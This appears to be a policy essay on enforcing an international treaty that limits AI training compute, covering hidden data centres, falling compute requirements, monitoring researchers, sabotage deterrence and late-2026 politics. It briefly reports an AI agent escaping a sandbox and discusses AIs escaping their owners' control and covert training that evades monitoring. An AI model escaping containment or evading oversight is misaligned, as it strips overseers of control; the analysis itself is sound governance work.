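Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Researchers estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out even a secret site with 100,000 H100s, although one that large would be difficult to hide. Spies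 and whistleblowers might find sites that satellites miss, and intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities.

### A limit that loses its value

A fixed limit on computation protects people less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher on MIRI's own Technical Governance Team, found a much faster decline. It compared models released between 2023 and 2025 to find the smallest training run that had reached each level of ability. The computation needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging. The researcher forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

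In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in AI models came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months.

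The next table shows how long it would take for training that needs 10²⁶ operations today to need only 10²⁴, and then only 10²², if algorithms kept improving at a steady rate.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Until 10²⁴ is enough | Until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in 18 days, so at the 20-fold rate, anyone with half a million dollars could train something like a current leading model in about three years without breaking the limits on chips or telling anybody. To make this take five years again, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster a hundredfold, to about one-sixth of an H100, or roughly one high-end gaming card.

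In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models but not all, so the strongest ones may have taken more computation. The trend could also slow under a treaty, because part of the recent improvement may come from training small models on the outputs of stronger ones, and a treaty would keep stronger ones from appearing. Even so, the figures support a low limit. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the level that most of this year's Claude models stayed under. McCandlish wants existing laws on large developers to apply from 10²⁵ operations.

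### Watching the researchers

A limit on computation can therefore last only if governments also slow the improvement of algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors inside AI companies, and software that scans a company's code for banned experiments. America's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than two billion dollars since 2010.

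These measures would work best on people who have something to lose. Scher estimates that probably tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and guesses that making their work illegal would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. As a rough illustration, if algorithmic progress then took ten times as long as it does at the 20-fold rate, each hundredfold fall in the computation needed would take 15 years instead of 18 months, and a treaty could adjust to that pace.

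But researchers need little equipment to work in secret. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A banned laboratory could therefore do much of its work on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. It would need far more chips to confirm that an idea worked at a large scale, and inspectors would be more likely to notice those.

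AI systems could also do the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. People can copy an AI system that does research at will, and a small model running on home hardware is much harder to find than a team of scientists. However, governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same legal objections. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, mainly to control training, because the models of that time did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They accept that once models can do this, inspectors must also control how people use them. That would mean reading what ordinary users ask AI to do, so a treaty has to be more intrusive the longer governments wait.

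### A pledge without an enforcer

Even perfect inspectors can only report a violation. Ukraine's experience with the 1994 Budapest Memorandum shows how little a written promise is worth when nobody has to act on a violation. About 1,900 long-range Soviet nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

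The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine "assurances", not a commitment to defend it. American negotiators deliberately avoided the word "guarantees", which they used for military allies. The signatories promised to consult one another if a dispute arose, and to ask the UN Security Council for help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. It could also veto any action by the Security Council, the only institution named in the text.

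Countries that joined an AI treaty could be in a similar position. They would hand over control of their large clusters within months, and their safety would then depend for decades on how the United States and China behaved. The MIRI draft is stronger than the Budapest Memorandum because it lists penalties and lets any member impose them. But it permits Protective Actions without requiring them, so no country would have to risk a war to stop a violator.

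Enforcers would have a stronger motive than they had in Ukraine, since a superintelligence built anywhere could threaten them too. That motive depends on their leaders believing in the danger. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. A leader who thought superintelligence would be safe and enormously profitable might prefer to join the violator.

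### Punishing violators

David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI policy, argues for punishments that are disproportionate to the offence. When cheating is hard to detect, deterring it requires penalties that look excessive in the individual case. Suppose a government would gain 100 from cheating if it were not caught, and would gain nothing and face a penalty if it were. With an even chance of being caught, any penalty above 100 would deter it. If the chance were only 10 per cent, as it might be for a small hidden site, the penalty would have to exceed 0.9 × 100 / 0.1 = 900.

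Threats of very large punishments are also hard to believe. A government that threatens to cripple another country's economy over one data centre may back down, because carrying out the threat would hurt its own traders as well. A ruler who expects superintelligence to bring total victory may think that no one could impose a penalty afterwards. Deterrence would then depend almost entirely on stopping the project before it succeeded.

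Mistakes would also do harm. Suppose 1,000 suspicious buildings include one secret data centre, and investigators have a method that catches it 90 per cent of the time but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. They would flag about ten innocent buildings, so a flagged building would have only about a one in twelve chance of being the secret data centre. Inspectors would have to look inside before anybody imposed a severe punishment.

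### When governments may use force

International law limits when countries may use force to enforce a treaty on AI. The UN Charter forbids countries to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Many governments and lawyers accept that a country may strike first if an attack is imminent and cannot be stopped any other way. Far fewer accept a strike against a danger that might appear in several years. When Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

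A training run is not an armed attack, and it may be unclear whether it will produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat could justify acting early in self-defence. They try to strengthen this claim with a draft agreement in which members agree in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. Members of the African Union set some precedent by giving the Union the right to intervene in their countries to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the AI agreement could not bind countries that never signed it, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict.

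The law is even less clear if an AI has escaped its owners' control. It might attack one country from data centres in another whose government had done nothing wrong. The United States and some other countries claim a right to use force against armed groups on the territory of a state that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Other governments reject this doctrine, and it is uncertain whether it would apply to a computer program. The country where the AI was running would often have good reason to consent to the use of force, because it would be in danger too. The law would matter most when that country refused, perhaps because it believed it could regain control of the AI or suspected its rivals wanted to destroy its AI industry.

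### Deterrence by sabotage

Powerful governments might restrain one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and could bomb data centres if those failed. The threat of sabotage would lead each side to hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends making the steps of escalation clear and building large data centres away from cities.

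In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to happen before a rival succeeds, when the attacker is still guessing what the rival will achieve. Sabotage may also only delay the rival, because bombing a data centre does not destroy algorithms or copies of a model stored elsewhere. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the attacker would risk a catastrophic war for a delay of a few months.

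Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may also misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence. If they miss signs of progress, they will act too late, and if they mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance, they may start a needless war. Better algorithms make a rival's progress harder to judge, since it no longer requires a larger data centre.

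A treaty could make sabotage somewhat safer by having both sides declare their sites, agree on limits and set up a place to raise suspicions. Countries could in turn use sabotage to enforce the treaty. Both would still depend on the same few countries, since hardly any others could damage a well-defended American or Chinese project.

### Two hegemons instead of one

Together, the United States and China could probably make almost any other country comply, because they have the largest AI industries and their combined sanctions would be very hard to withstand. For those countries, the treaty would work much as the ban on conquest did after 1945, according to the hegemon reading.

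It is much less clear who would make the two countries comply. Under the MIRI draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the approval of every council member, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The council decides by consensus, so a member could presumably also block a finding against itself. Each government would keep its own intelligence services and could act on what they discovered, but its final remedy would be sabotage or war against a nuclear power. Unlike Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, neither country would face an enforcer far stronger than itself.

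The agreement would also have to survive changes of government in both China and the United States. If each had a 2 per cent chance a year of leaving, independently of the other, the chance that both would still be members after 20 years would be only about 45 per cent. The rules for leaving would be hard to apply to either country. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, though it was far weaker than either of them. The world has lived with a few new nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues fear that it could not survive even one misaligned superintelligence.

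Other countries could provide some restraint. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three main makers of AI memory are South Korean. If these governments agreed to cut off any country that broke the treaty, even a superpower, that country would struggle to replace its chips as they wore out. But a country that already had millions of chips could do a great deal of training before the shortage mattered. The superpowers might instead trust an AI such as Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty, but it would need to be strong enough to overrule them both and would bring back all the problems of a dominant AI.

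### What the enforcers could do with their power

The same treaty would give the two council members great power over everyone else. They could amend it between themselves, while the other members could only make suggestions. The draft also allows for devices that would let the council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify how people were using them. A country whose hospitals, banks and army ran on AI would have to consider the possibility of a shutdown in any quarrel with Washington or Beijing, even one unrelated to superintelligence. Its people would be safer from AI but have less say over a technology they depended on.

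Scher and colleagues concede that governments could also misuse the treaty against their own citizens. The treaty would concentrate AI hardware in known places, give officials access to training data and require them to track researchers. Scher's later list of measures adds monitoring software on work computers, lie detectors and sting operations, and suggests penalties could include prison. A government could try to silence a critic who worked in computing by accusing them of banned research, and the evidence might be secret.

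They answer that the world is heading for something worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries to reduce the risk of abuse. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon, but weaker if development would have stalled anyway, because people would then have accepted the surveillance for little benefit.

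The treaty would also leave today's AI in use. Companies could go on replacing workers with it, and governments could use it to watch their citizens or depend on them less. People would keep their advantage over machines in war but could still lose influence through the slow changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### The politics of late 2026

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI wants shared rules because a company that is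 cautious alone can fall behind its competitors. It says this happened after it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September because an agent had escaped from a sandbox.

The company has not said where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea of a shared measure and publishes his company's results. But perplexity does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to write code and solve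 scientific problems. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable in that stage.

Governments have discussed AI at the United Nations without agreeing to any such limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can order a company to stop training a model. Like the MIRI draft, a binding Security Council decision would need the consent of both the United States and China.

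U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. If it did, American police and courts could enforce the ban at home, but the United States would still need an agreement with China to be sure it was not giving up its lead.

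Chinese officials have also become more open about the danger. In November, the Communist Party journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, the government's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Neither step commits China to stop training larger models or to admit foreign inspectors.

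Scher and colleagues suggest the two governments begin with measures that require less trust, such as a hotline for AI emergencies and an exchange of the locations of large data centres. Satellites can already photograph most of those sites, so each side could check the other's list against its own images.
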